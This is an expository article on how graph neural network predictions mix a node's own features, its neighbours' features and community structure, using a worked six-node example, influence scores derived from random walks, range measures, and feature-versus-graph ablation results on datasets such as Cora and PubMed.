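# How a graph neural network's prediction mixes node features, neighbours and communities, and why this makes it hard to explain

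## What a graph neural network computes and what an explanation must divide

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. The nodes and edges might be scientific papers and citations, people and friendships, or atoms and chemical bonds. Each node has a list of numbers called its features, which might record the words that occur in a paper or the element and charge of an atom. GNNs are used to sort documents by topic, monitor financial transactions, help search for genes that drive tumour growth, and estimate molecular properties that would otherwise take expensive laboratory work to measure. To predict something about one node, the network repeatedly averages or sums numbers along the edges. The output therefore mixes the node's own features with those of the nodes around it, in proportions that depend on how the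 edges connect them. Explaining the prediction requires separating these contributions.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) write the network's input as two tables. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The network maps both tables to a prediction $y$, written $(X, A) \to y$. These tables can be large. Cora, a citation network that Kipf and Welling (2016) used to test their model in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and 1,433 features per paper, so $X$ alone has nearly 3.9 million entries.

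In node classification, the network assigns each node a label from a fixed set, such as the seven topics in Cora. Labels are often scarce. Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic, though the network had the words and citations of every paper. In graph classification, a whole graph gets one label, such as whether a molecule is effective against a bacterium. A final "readout" step pools all the nodes into one list of numbers before the network classifies the graph. The *target node* is the node whose prediction someone wants to explain, and its *own features* are the input numbers attached to that node.

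### Message passing

The step that does the mixing is message passing. The network repeats it once per layer, and each time every node updates its representation (its current list of numbers, which starts out as its features) from its own and its neighbours' current representations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, give the general form:

$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

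$v$ is a node, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(k)}$ is its representation after layer $k$. AGGREGATE combines the neighbours' unordered representations into a single list $a_v^{(k)}$. COMBINE merges that list with the node's own representation from the previous layer. After the last layer, a classifier turns the target node's representation into a score.

The choice of AGGREGATE limits what information a node receives about its neighbours. A sum preserves how many neighbours of each kind there are, a mean preserves only their proportions, and a maximum preserves only which kinds occur. If every node carried the number 1, a sum over neighbours would return each node's number of neighbours, while a mean would return 1 for every node, whatever its edges. So in a network that averages, edges affect the output only by determining which nodes' features are mixed and in what proportions.

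The graph convolutional network (GCN) is of this averaging kind, and it folds the two steps into one. In the version that Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, analyse, layer $l$ computes

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_l \cdot \frac{1}{\widetilde{\deg}(v)} \sum_{u \in \widetilde{N}(v)} h_u^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Here $\widetilde{N}(v)$ is the set containing the node $v$ and its neighbours, and $\widetilde{\deg}(v)$ is the number of nodes in that set, so the sum divided by $\widetilde{\deg}(v)$ is a plain mean in which the node counts as one of its own neighbours. $W_l$ is a matrix of weights that the network learns in training and applies identically at every node. ReLU is a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. Kipf and Welling's original layer differs only in dividing each term by the square root of the product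 of the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of edges, including the added link to themselves), so a neighbour with many links counts for less.

Each message-passing layer brings in nodes one step further away, so the *receptive field* of a target node is the set of all nodes within as many steps of it as the network has layers. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first explanation methods for GNNs. It relies on the fact that the part of the graph that feeds into a node's computation, with its features, fully determines the prediction there, so an explanation can leave out the rest of the graph. How much this excludes depends on the node's position. In a Google Plus social network that Xu and colleagues examined, a walk from a node in the densely linked core soon reached almost the entire graph, whereas the same number of steps from a node in the sparse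 outer part reached a small fraction of it.

### A six-node example

Consider a graph with six nodes, in which nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and the edge 3–4 joins the two. Each node has one number as its feature, with values $x = (-1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1)$ for nodes 1 to 6. The model averages over each node and its neighbours twice, using two GCN layers with the weight fixed at 1 and no ReLU. A positive final score means class A and a negative one class B.

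| Node | Feature | After round one | After round two (score) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 8/36 ≈ 0.22 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 8/36 ≈ 0.22 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/24 ≈ 0.04 | A |
| 4 | −1 | −1/2 | −5/8 ≈ −0.63 | B |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −5/6 ≈ −0.83 | B |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −5/6 ≈ −0.83 | B |

In round one, nodes 1 and 2 each average −1, 1 and 1 and get 1/3. Node 3 also has node 4 as a neighbour, so it averages −1, 1, 1 and −1 and gets 0. In round two, node 1 averages 1/3, 1/3 and 0 and gets 2/9. This equals 8/36, and thirty-sixths are convenient for writing the weights behind the score.

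Node 1 is therefore assigned to class A, although its own feature, −1, points to class B. One explanation is that its two neighbours both have a feature of 1. Another is that it belongs to a tightly linked group that keeps passing the same three numbers among its nodes and has only one edge to the side of the graph where every feature is negative. Both descriptions are true, but the table alone does not show how much of the 0.22 to attribute to each.

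The receptive field limits which nodes' features can affect a prediction. With two layers, node 1's receptive field is nodes 1 to 4. Nodes 5 and 6 are three steps away, so changing their features would not change node 1's score. The receptive field is a slightly less exact guide to which edges matter. With Kipf and Welling's original normalisation, the edges from node 4 to nodes 5 and 6 would still affect node 1's score a little, because they raise node 4's degree and so shrink the weight on node 4's feature value of −1.

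### Three sources of one prediction

A graph neural network's prediction for a target node can come from three sources: the node's own features, the features of its neighbours (including distant ones reached through nearer ones), and properties of the wider graph, such as which community the node belongs to. The first two are easy to locate because they are entries in different rows of $X$. Nerini and colleagues keep the target's row separate from the others when they measure how reproducible an explanation is.

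A *community* is a group of nodes with many more edges among themselves than to the rest of the graph. Each triangle in the example is one, since six of the seven edges run inside a triangle. Modularity, a common measure of how good such a division is, compares the number of edges inside the groups with the number expected if edges were placed at random but each node kept its degree. Here the expected number is 3.5, so the modularity is (6 − 3.5)/7, or about 0.36. A large positive value means that the groups hold unusually many edges (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024, *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*).

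Communities matter to a GNN because repeated averaging tends to give their members similar representations. *On the Impact of Communities on Semi-supervised Classification Using Graph Neural Networks* (Hussain, Duricic and colleagues, 2020) attributes this similarity to the dense links within a community. Nodes 1 and 2 are an extreme case. Their features are opposite, −1 and 1, but their representations are identical after one round because both have averaged over the same three nodes.

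Whether that helps depends on *homophily*, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, measured as the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same label. When homophily is high, averaging pools similar nodes and cancels noise, but when it is low, averaging blurs the classes together. If the true labels follow the triangles, homophily in the example is 6/7. If node 1 belongs to class B instead, as its feature suggests, the edges 1–2 and 1–3 also join different labels, and homophily drops to 4/7. The communities are the same in both cases, because they depend on edges alone. Communities and labels can also differ in real graphs. Hussain and colleagues give the example of university web pages with labels such as "staff" and "project". A staff member's page may link to projects rather than to other staff, so pages that cluster together need not share a label.

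In *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2025) prove that, for GCNs with this same averaging, the edges can also change how relevant a feature is to the output. A feature that separates the classes well on its own may make predictions worse once the network has averaged it across edges between classes, so any ranking of the features has to take the graph into account.

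Most explanations take the form of an *attribution*, a number given to each input that says how much it contributed to one prediction. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses the example of a model that decides on loans, where attributions measure how influential each feature was for a particular applicant. For a GNN the natural inputs are the feature entries and the edges, so an attribution for the six-node graph would have six numbers for features and seven for edges. None of the thirteen is for community membership. Node 1's membership in the left-hand triangle is a pattern across many entries of $A$: the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are present, and nearly all the possible edges to the other side are missing. Changing the pattern means changing several of those entries, and each change also alters which features get mixed and with what weight. For example, the edge 2–3 affects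 node 1's score because it helps determine what nodes 2 and 3 pass on, even though it doesn't touch node 1 or bring any new node within its reach.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, put the difficulty in a phrase: GNNs "tightly entangle the input graph into the neural network structure". In an ordinary neural network the whole input comes in at the first layer, and the wiring above it is fixed. In a GNN the graph *is* the wiring, and it comes in again at every layer. For the example one can write this out. Let $P$ be the matrix that averages each node with its neighbours. The scores are then

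$$s = P(Px)$$

where the features appear once and the graph appears twice, multiplied by itself. Node 4's −1 can reach node 1 only if it crosses the edge 3–4 in round one and the edge 1–3 in round two. Delete either edge and the whole contribution is gone, so there is no obvious way to say what share of it each edge deserves. Ying and colleagues describe a related case, in which an edge matters only when another path in the graph closes a cycle with it. Attributing the score to nodes alone does not get round the problem. As Schnake and colleagues object, it leaves open whether a node is important by itself or because of its connections, and their own method, GNN-LRP, scores routes through the graph for this reason.

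### Explaining the model and explaining the data

"Why is node 1 in class A?" can mean two things. It can be a question about what this trained model used to arrive at 0.22, or about what information the data contain about node 1's label, meaning whether features, neighbours or communities are associated with class A in general. Only the question about the data requires true labels, because the model's score and everything that went into it stay the same whether node 1 is really an A or a B.

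Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how far attributions can diverge even on tabular data, without graphs. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey records of 25,535 people, and left out body mass index. An attribution method that varies each feature independently of the rest gave body mass index no credit. Another method, which respects the correlations among features, gave it some credit because it is correlated with features the model uses. The second result is wrong as a description of the model but reasonable as a description of the information in the data about mortality.

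They think the choice of attribution should depend on its purpose, and they tested each purpose separately. For loan applicants, they reset up to ten features per person to the average, following the ranking from each kind of attribution. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster with the attributions that were true to the model. For a problem in cancer biology, they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the attributions that were true to the data recovered more of the 40. They designed the simulation themselves, but the contrast is what one would expect, because an applicant has to deal with the bank's actual model, while a biologist wants to find the genes and doesn't need to explain any particular model.

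Work on GNNs pursues both aims, sometimes under the same name. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for networks that fill in missing facts in a database of linked entities, comes with a test it calls "phenomenon-focused", which feeds the explanation back into the network and checks whether the network still predicts the *true* entity. Nerini and colleagues argue instead that an explanation has to reflect the model's behaviour, because the model may have picked up patterns that differ from the ones people had in mind when they labelled the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) can aim only at being true to the data, because it estimates attributions from data and predictions alone, without querying the model.

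The two readings are especially easy to confuse on graphs, because under homophily a node's own features, its neighbours' features and its community tend to give the same information about its label. Suppose again that the triangles are the true classes. A classifier that used only each node's own number would get five of the six nodes right, missing node 1. Community membership predicts all six labels correctly, but this classifier would not use it for any of them.

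## Measuring which nodes a prediction draws on

To see which nodes a trained model uses for one prediction, one can change a single node's features very slightly and measure how much the target node's output changes. The effect is zero for nodes outside the target's receptive field and varies among the nodes inside it. Later measures build on Xu and colleagues' definition of this effect.

### The influence score

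Call the target node $v$, and let $u$ be any node of the graph, $v$ included. The Jacobian of $v$ with respect to $u$ is a table of derivatives, with one entry for each pair of a number in $v$'s final representation $h_v^{(k)}$ and a number in $u$'s input features $h_u^{(0)}$. The influence score $I(v,u)$ is the sum of the absolute values of all these entries, and dividing it by the total over all nodes $z$ gives the influence distribution $I_v$:

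$$I(v,u)=\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial h_{v,i}^{(k)}}{\partial h_{u,j}^{(0)}}\right|, \qquad I_v(u)=\frac{I(v,u)}{\sum_z I(v,z)}$$

The values of $I_v$ add up to 1, so we can read them as shares. Without the absolute values, a positive derivative for one feature could cancel a negative one for another. Xu and colleagues include the absolute values in their definition but drop them from their compact formula for the distribution. *Just Jump* (Fey, 2019) writes them out.

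### Why influence follows a random walk

For a GCN that averages, Xu and colleagues prove that the influence distribution follows, in expectation, from the graph alone. Differentiating one averaging layer gives

$$\frac{\partial h_v^{(l)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}=\frac{1}{\widetilde{\deg}(v)}\,G_v^{(l)}\,W_l\sum_{z\in\widetilde N(v)}\frac{\partial h_z^{(l-1)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}$$

Here $G_v^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 where the ReLU's input at node $v$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. Apart from $G_v^{(l)}$ and the weights $W_l$, the derivative for $v$ is the average of the previous layer's derivatives for $v$ and its neighbours.

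Each derivative on the right has the same form, so one can substitute again and again until only input features remain. At that point the derivative is the identity matrix for $u$ itself and zero for every other node. What survives is one term for each walk that leads from $v$ to $u$ in $k$ steps, where a step follows an edge or stays in place:

$$\frac{\partial h_v^{(k)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}=\sum_{\text{walks }p}\;\prod_{l=k}^{1}\frac{1}{\widetilde{\deg}(v_p^l)}\,G_{v_p^l}^{(l)}\,W_l$$

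The symbol $v_p^l$ stands for the node that walk $p$ occupies at layer $l$, so $v_p^k=v$ and $v_p^0=u$.

The gates are the awkward part, because they depend on the features. Xu and colleagues assume that every path through the network's units is active with the same probability $\rho$. The expected Jacobian is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_v^{(k)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}\right]=\rho\,W_k\cdots W_1\left(\sum_{\text{walks }p}\;\prod_{l=k}^{1}\frac{1}{\widetilde{\deg}(v_p^l)}\right)$$

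Everything in front of the bracket is the same for every $u$, so it cancels in the normalisation. The bracket is the probability that a $k$-step random walk from $v$ ends at $u$, if each step picks uniformly from the current node and its neighbours. This is because the probability of a particular walk is the product of the terms $1/\widetilde{\deg}$ along it, and the bracket sums these products over all such walks from $v$ to $u$. A two-layer GCN therefore draws on each node, in expectation, in proportion to the probability that a two-step random walk from the target ends there.

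The assumption that all paths are equally likely to be active can fail in a trained network, because the gates respond to the features and paths may be active more often in one region of the graph than in another. Paths are also blocked together, since a closed gate at a node blocks that unit for every walk through the node at that layer. A smaller problem is that the proof averages the Jacobian before taking absolute values, and with weights of mixed sign the average of the absolute values can be larger. Xu and colleagues compared influence maps of trained GCNs with random-walk maps from the same starting nodes and judged by eye that they were close.

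The same argument covers several variants of the averaging GCN. If a network gives some neighbours more weight than others, the walker is more likely to step to those neighbours. With residual connections, where each layer adds its input to its output, the walker is more likely to stay at its current node. Kipf and Welling's original normalisation changes the probabilities only slightly, especially if the nodes at the two ends of the walk have similar degrees.

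### The weights in the six-node graph

The six-node model has a fixed weight of 1 and no ReLU, so the result holds exactly and needs no assumption about gates. A walker from node 1 is at node 1, 2 or 3 after one step, with probability 1/3 each. From node 1 or 2 the next step leads to nodes 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each, and from node 3 it leads to nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1/4 each. The chance of ending at node 1 is thus

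$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac{11}{36}$$

Nodes 2 and 3 have the same chance, and node 4 has a chance of $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{3}{36}$. Since the model is linear, each node's contribution to the score is its weight times its feature.

| Node | Feature | Weight for node 1 | Contribution | Weight for node 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 11/36 | −11/36 | 11/48 | −11/48 |
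| 2 | 1 | 11/36 | +11/36 | 11/48 | +11/48 |
| 3 | 1 | 11/36 | +11/36 | 14/48 | +14/48 |
| 4 | −1 | 3/36 | −3/36 | 6/48 | −6/48 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3/48 | −3/48 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3/48 | −3/48 |
| Sum | | 1 | 8/36 | 1 | 2/48 |

Node 1's own feature contributes −11/36 to its score, its two neighbours +22/36 and node 4 −3/36. Node 3 is also in class A, and the model and number of layers are the same, but its score draws on a different mix. The contributions from nodes 1 and 2 cancel, and node 3's own +14/48 narrowly outweighs the −12/48 from the right-hand triangle. A quarter of node 3's weight falls on that triangle, compared with a twelfth of node 1's. The mixes differ only because the two nodes have different positions in the graph.

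Kipf and Welling's normalisation would give node 1 an influence distribution of about 32, 32, 28 and 8 per cent over nodes 1 to 4, compared with 31, 31, 31 and 8 per cent under plain averaging. Adding a ReLU after round one changes the distribution more. Node 3's value is then exactly 0, where Xu and colleagues set the ReLU's derivative to zero, so walks with node 3 in the middle contribute nothing. Node 1's score is still 8/36, but its influence distribution is now one third on each of nodes 1, 2 and 3 and zero on node 4.

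### Communities, dense cores and tree-like parts

A walker in the left-hand triangle can leave it only from node 3. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 have 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 possible next steps in total, and only one leads out. After two steps from node 1, 92 per cent of the weight is still inside the triangle, and after six steps 73 per cent, although a long enough walk would spend equal time in each triangle. Any community with many internal edges and few exits traps walks in this way. Its members' features mix mostly with one another for several layers before much comes in from outside, so community membership can shape a prediction even though it isn't given as an input.

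Large graphs often have a densely linked core without such narrow exits. Mathematicians call such a core an expander. If each step multiplies the number of nodes within reach by about ten, six steps reach about a million nodes. The shares of the nodes reached become nearly equal soon after. Xu and colleagues cite the known result that a walk in an expander is almost equally likely to be at any node after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. With that many layers, every node in the core influences every other about equally, so a node's representation describes the core as a whole and contains little about the node itself.

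In tree-like parts of a graph, branches are often connected by only one path, so a random walk keeps turning back and influence stays local for longer. Influence can then widen suddenly. In the Google Plus network, a walk starting in the sparse outer part reached the core after five steps and then spread quickly. One more layer may therefore barely change the mix of nodes behind the prediction for one node but change it greatly for another.

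As a remedy, Xu and colleagues proposed the jumping knowledge network, which keeps the representations from all layers and combines them at the end, in some versions separately for each node. If it takes their maximum, the influence distribution becomes a mixture of walks of zero to $k$ steps, in proportions that depend on the node's own values. On Cora, the best plain GCN had two layers and was 88.2 per cent accurate, while the best jumping network had six layers and was 89.6 per cent accurate. Influence in such a model no longer depends on the graph alone, so one has to compute the Jacobian. Fey did this for five-layer models on only one paper in Cora, chosen because a jumping network misclassified it and Fey's own model classified it correctly. The jumping network drew almost entirely on the paper itself and one nearby node, whereas Fey's model also drew on nodes further away.

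### Over-smoothing and over-squashing

*Over-smoothing* is the tendency of node representations to become more alike as layers are added. In terms of influence, the distributions for different target nodes approach the same one. In the six-node model, that limit is 3/20 on each of nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6 and 4/20 on each of nodes 3 and 4 for every target, and all six scores approach −0.3. Node 3 moves to class B with three layers and node 1 with six, even though the features and edges are unchanged. An influence map of a very deep version of this model would be accurate but nearly useless for telling one prediction from another.

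Pure averaging with fixed weights is an extreme case, however. In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) dispute the common belief that every GNN over-smooths. They ran several architectures on Cora with increasing depth and measured the squared differences between linked nodes' representations. The differences exploded in a network that sums over neighbours and collapsed in a GCN, but doubling the GCN's weight matrices made them explode too. Relative to the overall size of the representations, the GCN's differences stayed roughly flat, which suggests that the network was mostly rescaling the representations. Such rescaling doesn't affect the normalised influence in the six-node model, because doubling every weight changes only the scale.

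Some smoothing also helps. If the nodes in each class converge to a separate point before all nodes converge together, a classifier can still separate the classes, as it can in the six-node graph after two rounds. But individual nodes still become harder to distinguish. For example, nodes 1 and 2 have identical influence distributions from the first round on.

*Over-squashing* originally meant the loss of information when a rapidly growing number of messages has to fit into a fixed-length list of numbers. Researchers later also used the word for narrow crossings in the graph, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica propose separate names for the two problems. A computational bottleneck is a large number of messages feeding into one node's computation, counting repeats. For instance, 10 two-step walks and 1,352 six-step walks start at node 1, all of them among the same six nodes. A topological bottleneck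 is a narrow crossing such as the edge 3–4, through which everything from the right-hand triangle has to pass.

A single node's influence on a prediction can be very small for different reasons. A hub that averages its own features with those of a thousand neighbours gives each neighbour a share of only 1/1001 after one layer, even though no long distance or narrow crossing is involved. Opposite corners of a large square grid also have little influence on each other, because they are far apart, although the grid has no narrow crossing. A low influence score is therefore good evidence that the model barely responds to a node, but poor evidence of why. The reason matters when choosing a fix, because adding edges to relieve a narrow crossing also adds messages for nodes to combine.

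### How far the influence extends

An influence distribution over thousands of nodes is hard to read, and recent work condenses it into a distance. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, define the range of a prediction as the average distance to the nodes it draws on, weighted by influence:

$$\hat\rho_v=\sum_u I_v(u)\,d(v,u)$$

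The distance $d$ can be the number of steps on the shortest path. The formula follows from a few requirements. For example, if an output depends on a single node $r$ steps away, its range must be $r$. Separate interactions must also combine as an average weighted by their strength. For linear models with one feature, no other formula meets these requirements. In the six-node graph, the range is 28/36, or 0.78 steps, for node 1 and 40/48, or 0.83 steps, for node 3.

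Bamberger and colleagues then tracked the range of several models during training. On a task of labelling patches of an image, message-passing networks settled at two to three steps, and models with global attention, in which every node can receive information directly from every other, settled at about ten. Across the models, longer range went with better performance. On two peptide tasks that researchers had considered tests of long-range ability, the message-passing networks stayed at about one step and outperformed the attention models, which had longer ranges. Bamberger and colleagues infer that the peptide tasks depend mainly on nearby atoms. This inference draws a conclusion about the data from the models' behaviour, so its reliability depends on how good the models are. To support it, they use a synthetic task with a known range and show that the range of deep enough GCNs approached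 the known value as their error fell.

An average can hide a long tail. Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Enough*, instead defines the *realised range* $R_q(v)$ as the smallest radius around the target that holds at least a fraction $q$ of the total influence:

$$R_q(v)=\min\Big\{r:\sum_{u:\,d(v,u)\le r}p_v(u)\ge q\Big\}$$

The share $p_v(u)$ is much like $I_v(u)$, but Bianchi differentiates a single score, such as the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, and so excludes parts of the representation that don't affect the class. For node 1 in the example, 33/36 of the influence, or 92 per cent, comes from within one step, so $R_{90}$ is 1. For node 3, the share within one step is 42/48, or 87.5 per cent, so $R_{90}$ is 2. The realised range therefore differs between the two nodes even though their average distances are almost the same.

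Bianchi used it to compare models, including several that can draw on equally distant nodes. In one task, each node of a long path or ladder had to output a weighted average of inputs from the whole graph, with weights that fall off slowly. The table shows the squared error as a fraction of the squared target values.

| Model | Can reach | $R_{90}$ (steps) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP (learns its own depth) | 20 steps | 3.65 | 0.456 |
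| MP-SSM (linear recurrence) | 20 steps | 7.53 | 0.160 |
| GatedGCN (gated messages) | 20 steps | 10.06 | 0.126 |
| Stable-ChebNet (polynomial filter) | 20 steps | 13.78 | 0.023 |
| GraphGPS (adds global attention) | whole graph | 48.00 | 0.265 |

The first four models have the same receptive field, but their realised ranges differ almost fourfold. More long-range influence does not always mean lower error. GraphGPS placed 38.5 per cent of its influence beyond 20 steps and still had more than ten times the error of Stable-ChebNet.

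The contrast was even sharper on a copying task, in which the models had to copy one of five labels from a marked source node to a marked query node. They trained on distances of 2 to 10 steps. At 15 steps, well within the reach of both, Stable-ChebNet was right 99.7 per cent of the time and GatedGCN 20 per cent, which is chance. When Bianchi changed the source's label at that distance, GatedGCN's prediction never changed. Moving the query back to within 10 steps of the source in the same large graph restored correct copying, so the graph's size did not cause the failure.

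Slow spreading accounts for some of this gap between reach and use. On a long path, the walker of the averaging GCN moves left, stays or moves right with probability 1/3 each. The variance of its position grows by 2/3 per step, so its typical distance from the start after $T$ steps is $\sqrt{2T/3}$. With 24 layers, this distance is 4 steps and $R_{90}$ is 7. Doubling the distance to 8 takes 96 layers, and $R_{90}$ is then 13. Bianchi proves more generally that where walks spread by ordinary diffusion, doubling the realised range takes about four times as many updates. The result applies to averaging with nonnegative weights on graphs such as long paths, before the walk has spread over the whole graph. It does not apply to expanders, where a walk stops getting farther from its start within a few steps, or to filters like Stable-ChebNet's, which mix positive and negative weights and can need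 a number of updates that grows only nearly in proportion to the range.

Bianchi tested whether distant inputs improve predictions about molecules. The test used pairs of atoms from different molecules with identical surroundings out to two, three or four bonds, and the models had to identify which atom had the larger charge. With everything beyond the matching surroundings removed, the models could only guess. With the complete molecules, eight of nine models did reliably better than chance, and the best reached 69 per cent accuracy. The one model that did not do reliably better had only three layers.

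### What influence leaves out

A node's influence on a score differs from its contribution to that score. If node 2's feature were 0 instead of 1, its weight in node 1's score would still be 11/36, but it would add nothing. The score would be −3/36 and node 1 would be in class B. Influence also doesn't show which way a node pulls the score. Nodes 1 and 2 have equal influence on node 1's score, but their features, −1 and 1, pull it in opposite directions. In the linear example, multiplying each weight by the node's feature fixes both problems. With nonlinear layers, the products need not add up to the score, and a weight may combine several walks that should be credited separately.

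A derivative also describes the model only at the input where it is computed. With a ReLU after round one, node 4 had no influence on node 1 by this measure, but raising node 4's feature from −1 to 1 would lift node 3's intermediate value from 0 to 1/2 and node 1's score from 8/36 to 14/36. For features that cannot change by a tiny amount, such as whether a word occurs in a paper, Bianchi replaces the derivative with the average change in the score over substitutions that the task allows. Even a correctly computed range can mislead. One of Bianchi's models solves a system of equations for each prediction, and stopping the solver early raised its $R_{90}$ from about 20 to 39 steps but made its predictions far worse.

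Finally, the influence score is a derivative with respect to the features in $X$, with the edges in $A$ held fixed. It therefore assigns no number to an edge, and measuring an edge's effect requires changing or deleting it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica describe a graph where all the information that distinguishes the classes is in the edges. All nodes have identical features, every edge joins nodes of different classes, and the classes differ in their number of neighbours. One layer that sums over neighbours classifies every node correctly, but the influence score assigns equal influence to each neighbour's features, which are the same everywhere and cannot distinguish the classes.

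## Testing whether features, the graph or both carry the signal

Influence scores also don't show how much a model gains from having a graph at all. One way to measure this is to destroy the information in either the node features or the graph, train a new network on what is left and compare the accuracies. Navarro and colleagues did this for node classification, with five networks per dataset.

### The five networks

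| Network | Features | Graph | What it can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GNN | true | true | features and graph |
| Feature-only | true | none | each node's own features |
| Noise features | random numbers | true | graph |
| Shuffled features | true rows, reassigned to random nodes | true | graph |
| Random graph | true | same number of edges, placed at random | features, mixed across meaningless edges |

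The gap between the full GNN and the feature-only network measures what the graph adds beyond the node's own features, and the gap between the full GNN and the noise network measures what the features add beyond the graph. Random edges carry no information about the labels, so any gap between the feature-only and random-graph networks is damage done by mixing the features of unrelated nodes. Neither noise nor shuffled features describe the nodes they are assigned to, but shuffling keeps the real values, so a gap between these two networks must come from how the values are distributed.

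A network can learn from noise in node classification because the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph during training and the noise, as long as it stays the same throughout, identifies each node. Averaging gives nodes that share neighbours similar mixtures of the same random numbers, and the network can learn which mixtures go with which label. In the six-node graph, nodes 1 and 2 get identical representations whatever features they start with, so a network that has learned node 1's label will give node 2 the same one.

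Setting every node's feature to 1 also makes the features uninformative, but it is a much narrower test because the network can then use only local counts such as degrees. In *On Node Features for Graph Neural Networks* (Duong, Hoang and colleagues, 2019), a GNN whose only input feature was each node's degree scored 0.156 on Cora. With features from DeepWalk, which assigns similar numbers to nodes that random walks tend to visit together, it scored 0.728, almost the same as the 0.736 it reached with the papers' real words. The useful information in Cora's graph is about which papers are near each other, and a node's degree contains almost none of it.

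### Results on eight datasets

CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks like Cora. In Photo and Computers, nodes are Amazon products, edges join products that people often buy together, features come from the words of reviews, and labels are product categories. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin consist of linked web pages from computer science departments, and the label is the role of the person on the page. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

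| Dataset | Full GNN | Feature-only | Noise features | Shuffled features | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.83 | 74.21 | 82.92 | 76.53 | 36.97 |
| CiteSeer | 74.38 | 70.02 | 67.37 | 63.34 | 35.13 |
| PubMed | 88.85 | 88.65 | 76.23 | 47.42 | 67.07 |
| Photo | 94.04 | 88.73 | 89.92 | 66.76 | 30.52 |
| Computers | 90.58 | 81.63 | 85.49 | 51.09 | 37.64 |
| Cornell | 74.59 | 78.92 | 49.19 | 43.78 | 67.57 |
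| Texas | 82.70 | 82.70 | 55.68 | 52.97 | 70.27 |
| Wisconsin | 82.80 | 83.60 | 47.20 | 46.80 | 78.40 |

On Photo, either the features or the graph alone gives most of the accuracy achieved with both. How much each contributes depends on which is counted first. Counting the features first attributes 88.73 per cent to them and only 5.31 points to the graph, while counting the graph first attributes 89.92 per cent to it and only 4.12 points to the features. The feature-only network misclassifies 11.27 per cent of the test products and the noise network 10.08 per cent, so if both networks were tested on the same products, at least 78 per cent of those products were classified correctly by both. For these products, a trained GNN could be right by using the reviews, the purchases or some blend of the two, and we can't tell from these results which it used.

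On PubMed, adding the graph to the features improves the result by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Yet the same graph yields 76.23 per cent with noise features. The citations therefore carry information about a paper's topic, but the paper's words already supply nearly all of it. When adding a graph brings no gain, this is evidence that the graph is redundant given the features, and only the noise test can show whether it is also uninformative.

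PubMed scores only 47.42 per cent with shuffled features, so that test alone would make its graph look much less informative than the noise test does. Noise scores higher than shuffled features on all eight datasets, though on the web pages the differences are within the spread between runs. Navarro and colleagues explain that when features vary strongly between classes, shuffling gives nodes of the same class very different features. Another possible reason is that random vectors are distinctive, whereas the word lists of real papers overlap and so identify individual nodes less well.

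In the random-graph column, the network scores only 30.52 per cent on Photo, although the same features give 88.73 per cent without any graph. The score is low because the network could not keep each product's features separate from those of unrelated products, not because the features are weak.

On the web-page datasets, by contrast, features alone tie with the full GNN on Texas and lead it slightly on Cornell and Wisconsin, although standard deviations of 3 to 8 points make those leads unreliable. The true links with noise features do far worse, scoring 15 to 31 points below even random links with the true features. Homophily is low here because many links join people with different roles. A correct prediction for one of these pages may therefore not depend on evidence from the linked pages, even though the model is a GNN.

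Comparisons down a column are less reliable than those along a row, because Navarro and colleagues used different architectures for the three groups. They used GCNs for the citation networks. For the Amazon graphs they used graph isomorphism networks, which sum over neighbours, and for the web pages they used topology adaptive GCNs, which weight each distance from the target separately and can fall back on the node's own features. That last choice may partly explain the web pages' resistance to random edges.

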